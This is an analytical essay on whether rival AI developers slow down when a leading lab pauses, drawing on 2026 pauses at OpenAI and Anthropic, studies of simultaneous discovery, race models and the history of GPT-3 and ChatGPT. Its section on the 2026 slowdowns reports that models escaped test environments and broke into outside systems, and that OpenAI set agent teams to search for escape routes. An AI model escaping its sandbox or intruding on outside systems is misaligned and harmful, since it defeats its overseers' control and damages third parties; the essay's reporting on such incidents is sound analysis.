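DeepSeek's R1 did not make American companies cut their AI spending. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January, as some investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. But Microsoft kept to the plan it had announced before R1 came out, to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres. Meta announced spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 four days after R1's release, and Alphabet announced about $75 billion in early February. Budgets of this size take months to prepare, so most of that spending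 was probably not a response to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was also catching up from behind. R1 matched OpenAI's o1-mini on Epoch's index but did not beat the best American models, so the episode shows how leaders respond when a follower gains on them. Leaders in that position fear losing their lead, whereas a company might feel safer after the developer ahead of it withdraws.

### The slowdowns of 2026

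In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their own development, in several cases after their models had escaped test environments or broken into outside systems. Their decisions differed greatly in scope:

| Company | Period | What it stopped or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment |
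| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Work in some of its training environments |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |
| OpenAI | October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model |

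Training environments are the simulated tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining, a longer stage in which the model learns from a large body of text and other data.

OpenAI's summer slowdown went beyond the two-week pause. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it was still holding back much of the work on its next major model, Astra, until it had stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* (The Insider), which cites The Guardian. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was very far from back to normal.

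The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work but was shorter. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had used the time to block its research systems from the internet and to have teams of AI agents look for ways out of them, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had meanwhile reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving the release did not stop research, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

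Anthropic's last delay was the longest interruption to training and did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

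According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The rule partly removes the advantage a lab gets from using its newest model before anyone else can.

### What competitors did next

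Competitors matched some of Anthropic's promises but apparently did not match its delay. When Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, Altman joined him in promising outside evaluators employee-like access, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Altman also suggested OpenAI might postpone its share sale to concentrate on safety.

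On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that the accord contains no limit on speed and no penalties. In his model, if all the labs slowed to the pace that is best for them jointly, each would gain by speeding up again, which suggests that a voluntary limit would be fragile.

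The companies meanwhile kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Anthropic must have started work on Opus 5.5 before the pause, since the model came out only two days after OpenAI stopped training, so the dates alone don't show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause.

Google's launches are equally ambiguous. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and replaced it less than seven weeks later with Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, dated 18 November, Google claimed third place for the model on Artificial Analysis' index, just behind larger and slower models. Google certainly wasn't slowing down, but it announced Neon 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.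 It must also have started work on the Gemini 4 models well before October, so the pauses could at most have changed when it launched them.

There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's haste, but Meta had been spending heavily to catch up for more than a year and had reason to hurry whatever OpenAI did. International Business Times listed new products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late September and early October but none from xAI, so Musk's support for a slowdown did not visibly change xAI's plans.

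Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is a better case for the opening hypothesis. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. Between February and June, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro and held first place on Epoch's public index. It had been setting records every one to two months since December and did not noticeably speed up while Anthropic waited, so it seems to have benefited from the delay by carrying on as before.

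Publicly released frontier models showed no slowdown by December. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored above Epoch's earlier trend line, though the comparison is shaky because the scores come from different versions of the index.

### Why these pauses are weak tests

The pauses were too short to show up in such figures. At the usual pace, a complete stop would reduce progress on Epoch's index by about half a point over two weeks and 1.6 points over six weeks, both well within the three-point margin of error for a single leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only some of their work, so the loss should have been smaller still.

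Some of the effects could not have appeared by December, because companies had trained most of the autumn's models before or between the pauses. Anthropic's delay in pretraining affects a model it had not yet begun to build, so that model's release date will be more informative than anything from 2026.

Rivals also had little chance to react while the pauses lasted. OpenAI had already resumed the halted training by the time it described the two-week pause in August. Altman had mentioned a pause in training in July, according to Axios, but without dates a competitor couldn't plan around it. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Outsiders still can't check the original schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries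 legal risk, but objects that the company alone decides when the delay ends.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar criticism of Anthropic's summer pause. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. If rivals can't verify that a leader has slowed down, they have less reason to do the same. The 2026 pauses might therefore understate how far rivals would follow a visible withdrawal.

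Companies that slowed down at about the same time may have been reacting to the same alarm rather than to the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic had both suffered security failures, and both faced pressure from their employees and from politicians. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to stop development, and the White House was preparing to vet frontier models before release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind.

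OpenAI wasn't clearly the leader when it paused, either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been first on Epoch's public index since June, although OpenAI may have had a better model internally. Anthropic probably did lead when it postponed pretraining in November, but its lead was perhaps four to five months, so it could wait six weeks without giving up first place.

Everyone expected both companies to resume. A rival has little reason to cancel a chip order because a competitor has stopped training for two weeks, and little chance of winning customers from a competitor whose products are still on sale. A permanent exit would give rivals much stronger reasons to change their plans, but their response would still take time to measure. If they slowed by 16%, as in Gan's near-halt, the index would rise about 2.3 points a year less than usual. That difference would take more than a year to exceed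 the margin of error for one model.

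## What simultaneous invention and innovation races suggest

No leading AI developer has stopped work for long enough to show how its rivals would progress without it, but other fields have longer records. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, so the telephone would have arrived almost as soon without Bell. If most inventions had a second inventor that close behind, losing any one inventor or company would cause little delay.

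### Lists of discoveries with several discoverers

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway (Kelly, 2010). The sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases by 1961, most with only two discoverers. The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434 in a decade of manual searching, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025).

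Simultaneous discoveries were often made years apart. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In Merton's collection, about a fifth fell within a single year and about a third were ten years or more apart. But Kelly mentions three advances in chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, that separate discoverers made within about a month of each other.

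*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) claims that two or more teams developed almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Its own examples show that this depends heavily on what counts as the invention. Bell and Gray filed for the telephone on the same day in 1876, but Philip Reis had built a transmitter for sound 16 years earlier. Walter Hunt had a sewing machine ten years before Elias Howe, whom the Supreme Court treated as its inventor. A broader definition of an invention produces more co-inventors and longer gaps between them.

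Some of the history is also in dispute. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson say Lemley got the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, the early car industry, Watt's steam engine and penicillin. In his reply, *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complains of personal attacks and says their argument contains oddities. Even if he is right about every case, the famous inventions he chose tell us little about how often an ordinary advance has a second inventor.

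### Discoveries that only one person made

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out every discovery that only one person made. Historians can point to Gray as someone who could have invented the telephone without Bell, but they have no such evidence for an inventor with no known rival. Merton answered that most single discoveries would have been multiple ones if other scientists working toward the same result hadn't given up when they read that a colleague had reached it. Brooke, a historian of science, finds this one of the more plausible arguments for Merton's view. It is hard to test, however, because one can explain any single discovery as a race that ended early.

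Merton (1963) points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of scientists, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that the work would have taken a considerable number of people. By analogy, several companies together might replace a leading AI lab even if no single competitor could.

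To find out how common duplication is, one has to start from all the work in a field. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together studies that do this:

| What the researchers examined | Sign of duplication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Someone else had already published the result | About 2.5% over a whole project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams had independently worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
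| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents with applications from 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

Clancy thinks the figure for technical terms is too high, because one author may have used a new term in several papers. He puts the rate for academic papers at 2% to 3%.

To find duplicates, the management scholar Michaël Bikard instead looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that both papers contain the same idea. His algorithm found 10,927 of these "idea twins", many of them published back to back in the same issue of a journal, in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is less than one pair per 2,000 papers, but the algorithm can find a pair only if both papers have at least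 five citations and enough of the articles that cite them are available in full. Bikard's twins are therefore more useful for comparing people who had the same idea than for estimating how often this happens.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing a scientist's idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that the scientist dropped would have a 54% to 67% chance of remaining unpublished after 20 years. For an idea that attracts enough people to raise the annual rate to 10%, that chance falls to 12%. Important ideas attract more people. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that papers on protein structures with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

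Li and colleagues find the same unevenness among breakthroughs. They grouped 12,564 highly cited papers, each of which had largely displaced an earlier work, by the work they displaced. A few groups were much larger than expected under the Poisson distribution Merton had assumed, which arises when many rare events happen independently. An average rate of duplication is therefore too low for popular problems and too high for neglected ones.

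Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their method doesn't require the papers in a group to have appeared at about the same time. An inevitable advance could still come 20 years later without its discoverer. Automatic methods can also overcount. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 highly cited papers picked out by its own measure and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which left 34 independent cases.

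Most work at the AI frontier resembles work on the popular proteins. Several companies know which skills they want their next models to have and spend billions on getting them. If a rival needs three months on average to match a new model, its chance of doing so is about a third per month, far above the 10% per year in Clancy's example. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people work on them beforehand. A new training method that looks unpromising at first might be one of those.

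### A race without memory

Clancy's calculation assumes that the chance of invention is the same every year, however long people have been working on the problem. A blog post about mathematics, *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), makes the same assumption about proving theorems. Economists call such a race memoryless. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) used this kind of race to study how the number of competing firms affects the pace of invention.

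Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be each lab's chance of success per month, and Λ their sum. The average wait until some lab succeeds is 1/Λ months. If the departing lab's share of the total is *s*, the others are left with Λ(1 − *s*), and the wait becomes:

wait without the lab = (1/Λ) × 1/(1 − *s*)

Suppose three labs each have a one-in-36 chance per month. Their combined chance is one in 12 per month, so the average wait is 12 months. If one lab leaves, *s* is a third and the average wait grows to 18 months.

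This average delay of six months combines two different outcomes. In two-thirds of cases, one of the remaining labs would have won anyway, so the withdrawal causes no delay. In the other third, the departing lab would have won, and the others succeed an average of 18 months later than it would have. An observer who sees no delay after one withdrawal therefore can't conclude that the next one won't cause any.

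Epoch's scores allow a rough test of the formula. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models set a record on its index, about one every 70 days, and 13 of them came from OpenAI. In a memoryless race, OpenAI's 72% share would mean that the other companies together needed about 250 days on average to match a new OpenAI record. The 13 waits measured from the September table average 123 days. The formula's estimate is about twice that because it counts only who set each record. Rivals were already building models almost as strong, so they did not have to start over each time OpenAI released one.

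The formula also assumes that the remaining labs try as hard as before. In Loury's model, each firm makes a single investment at the start and invests more if it has fewer rivals, so a departure would cause less delay than the formula suggests. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead has firms pay for research as long as the race lasts. A firm with fewer rivals then spends less, so a departure would cause more delay than the formula suggests. AI labs make both kinds of payment, since they commit to data centres years ahead and pay staff and electricity bills every month. These general models, like the models built for AI, therefore don't settle whether the remaining labs would try harder or less hard after a departure.

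### Shared inputs and projects with many steps

The formula overestimates the delay when all the labs are waiting for the same thing. Lemley gives this kind of shared wait as one reason inventions coincide. If batteries suddenly become cheaper and last longer, many inventors can build portable devices that nobody could have built before. They finish at about the same time because they all needed the new battery first.

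AI labs wait for new generations of chips in a similar way. If the labs spend nine of the 12 months in the example waiting for chips that they all receive on the same day, they race only during the last three. Removing one lab lengthens those three months to four and a half, so the delay is a month and a half rather than six months. If the labs spend all 12 months waiting for chips, removing one causes no delay.

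A fixed supply of chips has a similar effect. Suppose the two remaining labs split the departed lab's chips equally. If a lab's chance of success is proportional to its chips, the two labs have the same total chance as the original three, and the wait stays at 12 months. If the chance is proportional only to the square root of a lab's chips, the wait grows to 14.7 months.

Both examples assume the shared input would have arrived without the departing lab. A leading developer's orders help pay for new chip factories and power stations, and its papers may supply methods that everyone uses. If the lab provides part of the shared input, its withdrawal can delay every competitor.

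A memoryless race also treats success as a single random event, but a frontier model takes many steps, from collecting data to testing the finished product. The more steps there are, the more good and bad luck average out. The table below shows the effect for three equal labs that start level and share nothing, where the first to finish takes 12 months on average. Each step is memoryless, and each lab must complete all the steps in order.

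| Steps | Wait with two labs, in months | Delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 12.4 | 0.4 |

With enough steps, luck hardly matters and the race becomes deterministic, so every lab's finishing date is predictable. Removing the fastest lab then delays success only by its lead over the second, as in the leave-one-out calculation. A leader's share of past successes is therefore a poor measure of the delay from removing it when rivals are close behind. Gan, who builds on Loury and on Dasgupta and Stiglitz, also makes labs' arrival dates deterministic.

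Engineering work on a known kind of model is closer to the bottom of the table, while the search for a new idea, such as a way to train models to reason, is closer to the top. The same withdrawal could therefore delay the next larger model by weeks and the next new method by much longer.

### How quickly industrial knowledge leaks

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms to measure how long companies keep their advances secret. Rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. A major product often took three years or more to develop, so rivals could learn of a project long before the company finished it.

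A competitor that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make its own version. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covers 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and in about half of the cases the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovator. Competitors had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

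Mansfield's evidence transfers fairly well to AI, because his companies were also commercial rivals that watched one another, poached staff and took competing products apart. AI companies catch up much faster than his manufacturers did, usually within months, partly because they start earlier. An imitator that needs 70% of the innovator's time takes years if it starts when the product goes on sale, but a lab already training its own model may need only weeks.

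Mansfield's figures are most useful when a rival starts late, for example because the leader developed an unfamiliar method in secret. If the method took the leader two years, a rival matching the average imitator in his sample would need almost 17 months. But the innovators in that sample usually stayed in business and kept selling something rivals could copy, which a leader that closed would not do.

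### Scientists who lost a colleague

Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors used the unexpected deaths of leading scientists as natural experiments to study what happens to a field afterward. Such deaths resemble a random trial because they have little to do with how the field was doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists. After the death, the collaborators' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

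*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole research fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. A star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and other scientists were unusually likely to cite their papers. The newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

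The collaborators' loss is the more relevant result for AI. It is small even for people who had worked closely with one of the best scientists in their field, and rival labs work much less closely with a leading developer than co-authors do with each other. But a company's closure would remove a whole organisation rather than one person, and would break up its teams.

The newcomers' success would be harder to repeat in frontier AI. A biologist can enter a neighbouring field with an ordinary grant, but a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars and several years. Established rivals could change direction more cheaply. Some might do so after the leader withdrew, if they had been copying its approach because customers expected it.

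### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War split the world's scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85% from its prewar level, according to Clancy's account of a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less similar every year until the war ended, so the two camps were not simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

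*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) compares scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from their own side. The First World War disrupted both groups' lives, so comparing them makes it easier to isolate the effect of losing access to foreign research. Those who had depended on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The decline was twice as large among those who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%.

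This is some of the best evidence that followers slow down without a leader. It suggests that access to the very best work matters most and that the remaining work is a poor substitute. The comparison fits a Chinese lab that relies on American models better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic. One company's withdrawal would also cut off much less knowledge than the war did.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Clancy cites work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on how Soviet mathematicians, led by Andrey Kolmogorov and later his student Vladimir Arnold, developed subjects that Americans had largely neglected in favor of others. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. Companies that sell to the same customers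 are less free to work on different things, so a gap of decades is unlikely for any skill that customers already want.

### Races to publish first

Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit protein structures before publishing them, to identify teams that had finished the same work at nearly the same time. This solves part of the selection problem, because the database records the runner-up as well as the winner. Teams that lost these races usually published anyway, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Without the winner, the structure would therefore have been available as soon as the runner-up was ready. But 97% of structures had only one team working on them, and so had no runner-up.

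In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), a study of how competition affects the work, Hill and Stein found that teams finished the most promising structures faster than the rest, but at lower quality by the database's objective measures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. That makes it more likely that fear of losing the race caused the hurry, and gives some support to the idea that competitors slow down when a rival leaves. But most of these teams were small, and their reward was academic credit. An AI company that has lost one rival usually has others, and it still has to repay investors.

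The race to sequence the human genome is a closer match for frontier AI in cost and number of competitors. A publicly funded project planned to finish by 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter's company, Celera, entered the race, and within months the public project moved its target to 2003 and added an early draft. Lemley notes that the two groups knew of each other's work and published their results within two months of each other. If Celera had withdrawn just before the end, a draft would have arrived at most two months later. If it had never entered, the delay would probably have been much longer, because the public project might have kept to its original schedule.

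The finish was close partly because Celera used the public project's data, as an AI developer might use a competitor's published methods. If the public project had stopped early, Celera would have had to produce more of the data itself and would probably have taken longer. Lemley suggests the fear of losing to a competitor can speed up invention, but finds the historical support for this "far from uniform".

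## When one firm's choice of direction mattered

Unlike the two teams that sequenced the human genome, the large AI labs of 2020 did not agree on a goal. OpenAI bet that a simple language model would become far more useful if it grew about a hundredfold, while richer competitors used their chips for other things. If nobody else would have made that bet for years, OpenAI's absence would have delayed today's AI by much more than the weeks or months that now separate rival releases.

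### From the transformer to GPT-3

Google published the transformer in June 2017. During training it processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Six months later, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured how much neural networks gain from more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took strong existing models for translation, language, images and speech. They trained versions of many sizes on slices of data, each about twice as large as the last, and recorded the best result for each slice. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

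error = α × *m*^β

Here *m* is the amount of training data, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066. Doubling the data cut the error by 4.4%, and halving the error would have taken about 39,000 times as much data. Changing the network design raised or lowered the error at every dataset size but left β almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that larger models and datasets would probably bring predictable gains, whereas better designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

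Baidu had tested kinds of network older than the transformer, and it didn't build a giant language model before OpenAI did. Other researchers continued the measurements. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted error from both model size and the amount of data, and cited three other studies since 2015 that had found power laws.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but released only a small version at first and withheld the full model until November. In January 2020 its researchers published scaling laws relating a transformer's prediction error, or loss, to parameters, data and compute. With enough data and training, loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. By that rule, a model with 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 should have a loss about 30% lower. OpenAI described a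 model of that size, GPT-3, in May.

The formula predicted the loss but not which abilities would come with a lower loss. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considered this a different kind of ability from GPT-2's, and more important than the extra facts GPT-3 had learned.

### What the other labs were training

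Several companies had already built language models larger than GPT-2:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

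Google had plenty of compute. Training Meena, an experimental chatbot, took roughly a third as much compute as GPT-3. But Google designed its language model T5 for developers to retrain on each task, such as translation or summarising, and did not expect it to learn tasks from a prompt. DeepMind concentrated on agents that learn by trial and error, mostly in games. According to Gwern, GPT-3 needed only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind had presented in 2017.

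The table gives a rough idea of how early GPT-3 was. The size of the largest model grew about elevenfold in the year before Turing-NLG. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. This estimate probably understates OpenAI's influence, because Nvidia based Megatron-LM on GPT-2's design. The growth might also have stopped without GPT-3. Before GPT-3 changed his mind, Gwern thought the results of mid-sized models such as T5, Meena and Turing-NLG showed the gains from scale beginning to fade, and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

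### How long others took to match GPT-3

For Rethink Priorities' 2022 project *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and consulted about 30 experts. The first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022.

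The seven-month figure runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for four months and DeepMind for nine. Without those delays, the papers would have appeared about 14 months apart, which is a better measure of DeepMind's lag.

Compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by experience in training large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to reproduce GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded by the time of the study. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with scale. After OpenAI showed this, they built several of their own, and DeepMind soon found a way to match GPT-3 with about a third of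 the training compute.

Cottier also considered what would have happened if OpenAI had not published its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. He estimates that another developer would have found the scaling laws, or built a model as capable as GPT-3, about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He warns that many of his conclusions rest on intuition and a few cases. His scenario is also narrower than withdrawal, because OpenAI has still released GPT-2 and persuaded many people that language models are worth enlarging. Without that earlier work, the delay would probably have been longer.

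### Would scaling have waited for years?

The argument that it would have waited has three premises:

1. OpenAI's competitors could have built GPT-3 but weren't trying to.
2. The published evidence had not persuaded them to try. Baidu's results had been public for two and a half years.
3. They would not have got there by small steps, because the gains from mid-sized models looked disappointing and the most impressive ability needed a much larger one.

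GPT-3's reception supports the second premise. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many researchers scoffed at the paper and thought the gains too small for such an expensive model. Since they doubted the approach at first even after seeing the result, few would have argued for it if the model hadn't been built. Gwern doubted in 2020 that many organisations would change course. Within two years several had trained their own GPT-3s, and Google and DeepMind were prioritising scaling. But they had seen GPT-3 by then, so their change of course doesn't show what they would have done without it.

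The usual reply is that several groups were converging on the same idea. The measurements from Baidu and the 2019 study fit this view, but measuring a trend is much cheaper than betting millions of dollars on it. The groups also weren't fully independent. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, had earlier worked at Baidu, where he was first author on the paper describing a speech recogniser that Hestness and colleagues later used in their tests. Better evidence of convergence comes from DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, has said that colleagues who worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then added an "organizational push". That weakens the first premise, although Irving could have brought the idea with him from OpenAI.

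The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, from 125 million parameters up, and their ability to learn from examples improved gradually with size. The 13-billion-parameter model already had some of this ability, so Google or Microsoft could have noticed something similar in a model they could already afford to train.

Testing the idea was also becoming cheaper. Cottier puts the compute for GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and for Meta's copy two years later at $1.7 million, mainly because of better chips and software. A company needed less confidence in the idea to try it at a seventh of the cost.

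A delay of one to two years therefore seems more likely than one of many years. That is still several times longer than most waits between rival models since 2023. The estimate depends on Google, Microsoft or Nvidia continuing to enlarge their models for commercial reasons, even if they didn't believe that scale was the way to general intelligence.

### The chatbots that companies held back

ChatGPT is a separate case because OpenAI's competitors had already built something similar. Google had LaMDA, the model it later used for Bard. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Neither company had opened its chatbot to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

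Anthropic and Google gave different reasons for holding back their systems. According to a February 2026 NDTV report, Amodei has said that Anthropic feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive considered LaMDA too unreliable. Both explanations make the companies look good, but the dates support the claim that they had working systems.

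If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the underlying technology would have been almost as advanced in December 2022. OpenAI had offered customers models trained to follow instructions since January 2022, and ChatGPT put an improved version on a free, convenient website. The company also already had GPT-4, a much stronger model, internally.

The effect on the market was larger, but perhaps still only a matter of months. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He had an interest in making OpenAI's lead sound small. Google was mainly worried about its reputation, which could have kept its chatbot private for longer if no competitor had gone first. Anthropic's reason for waiting would also have lasted until someone else released a chatbot.

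Smaller or bolder companies had already opened chatbots to the public before ChatGPT. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI opened a public test version in September. But the public had not yet seen a free chatbot as useful for ordinary work as ChatGPT.

The hardest date to estimate is when public attention would have come without ChatGPT. According to Business Insider (2024), Pichai said he had recognised the technology's importance years earlier but was "surprised" by the sudden public interest. Gwern thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw that interest, and that without ChatGPT it might have come with GPT-4 (released about three and a half months after ChatGPT) or even Claude 3 (about 15 months after). GPT-4 was also OpenAI's, so it couldn't have drawn that interest if the whole company had been absent.

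That attention then changed what others built. ChatGPT led Google to spend more and to focus its researchers on a single goal. DeepMind had been working on Gato, one network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. According to Gwern, that research ended when Google merged its labs and told them to build a competitor to ChatGPT. If he is right, the industry's largest research group dropped one of its own research directions to follow OpenAI's.

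### A second test with reasoning models

OpenAI introduced another new direction in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first public version of its first reasoning model. This time competitors followed much faster. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Alibaba released its reasoning model, QwQ, the following week. Google released one on 19 December, by which time a post on Willison's blog (2024) had named QwQ as an example of the approach. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the full R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5.

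DeepSeek had a head start. It had published the training method it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward, *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

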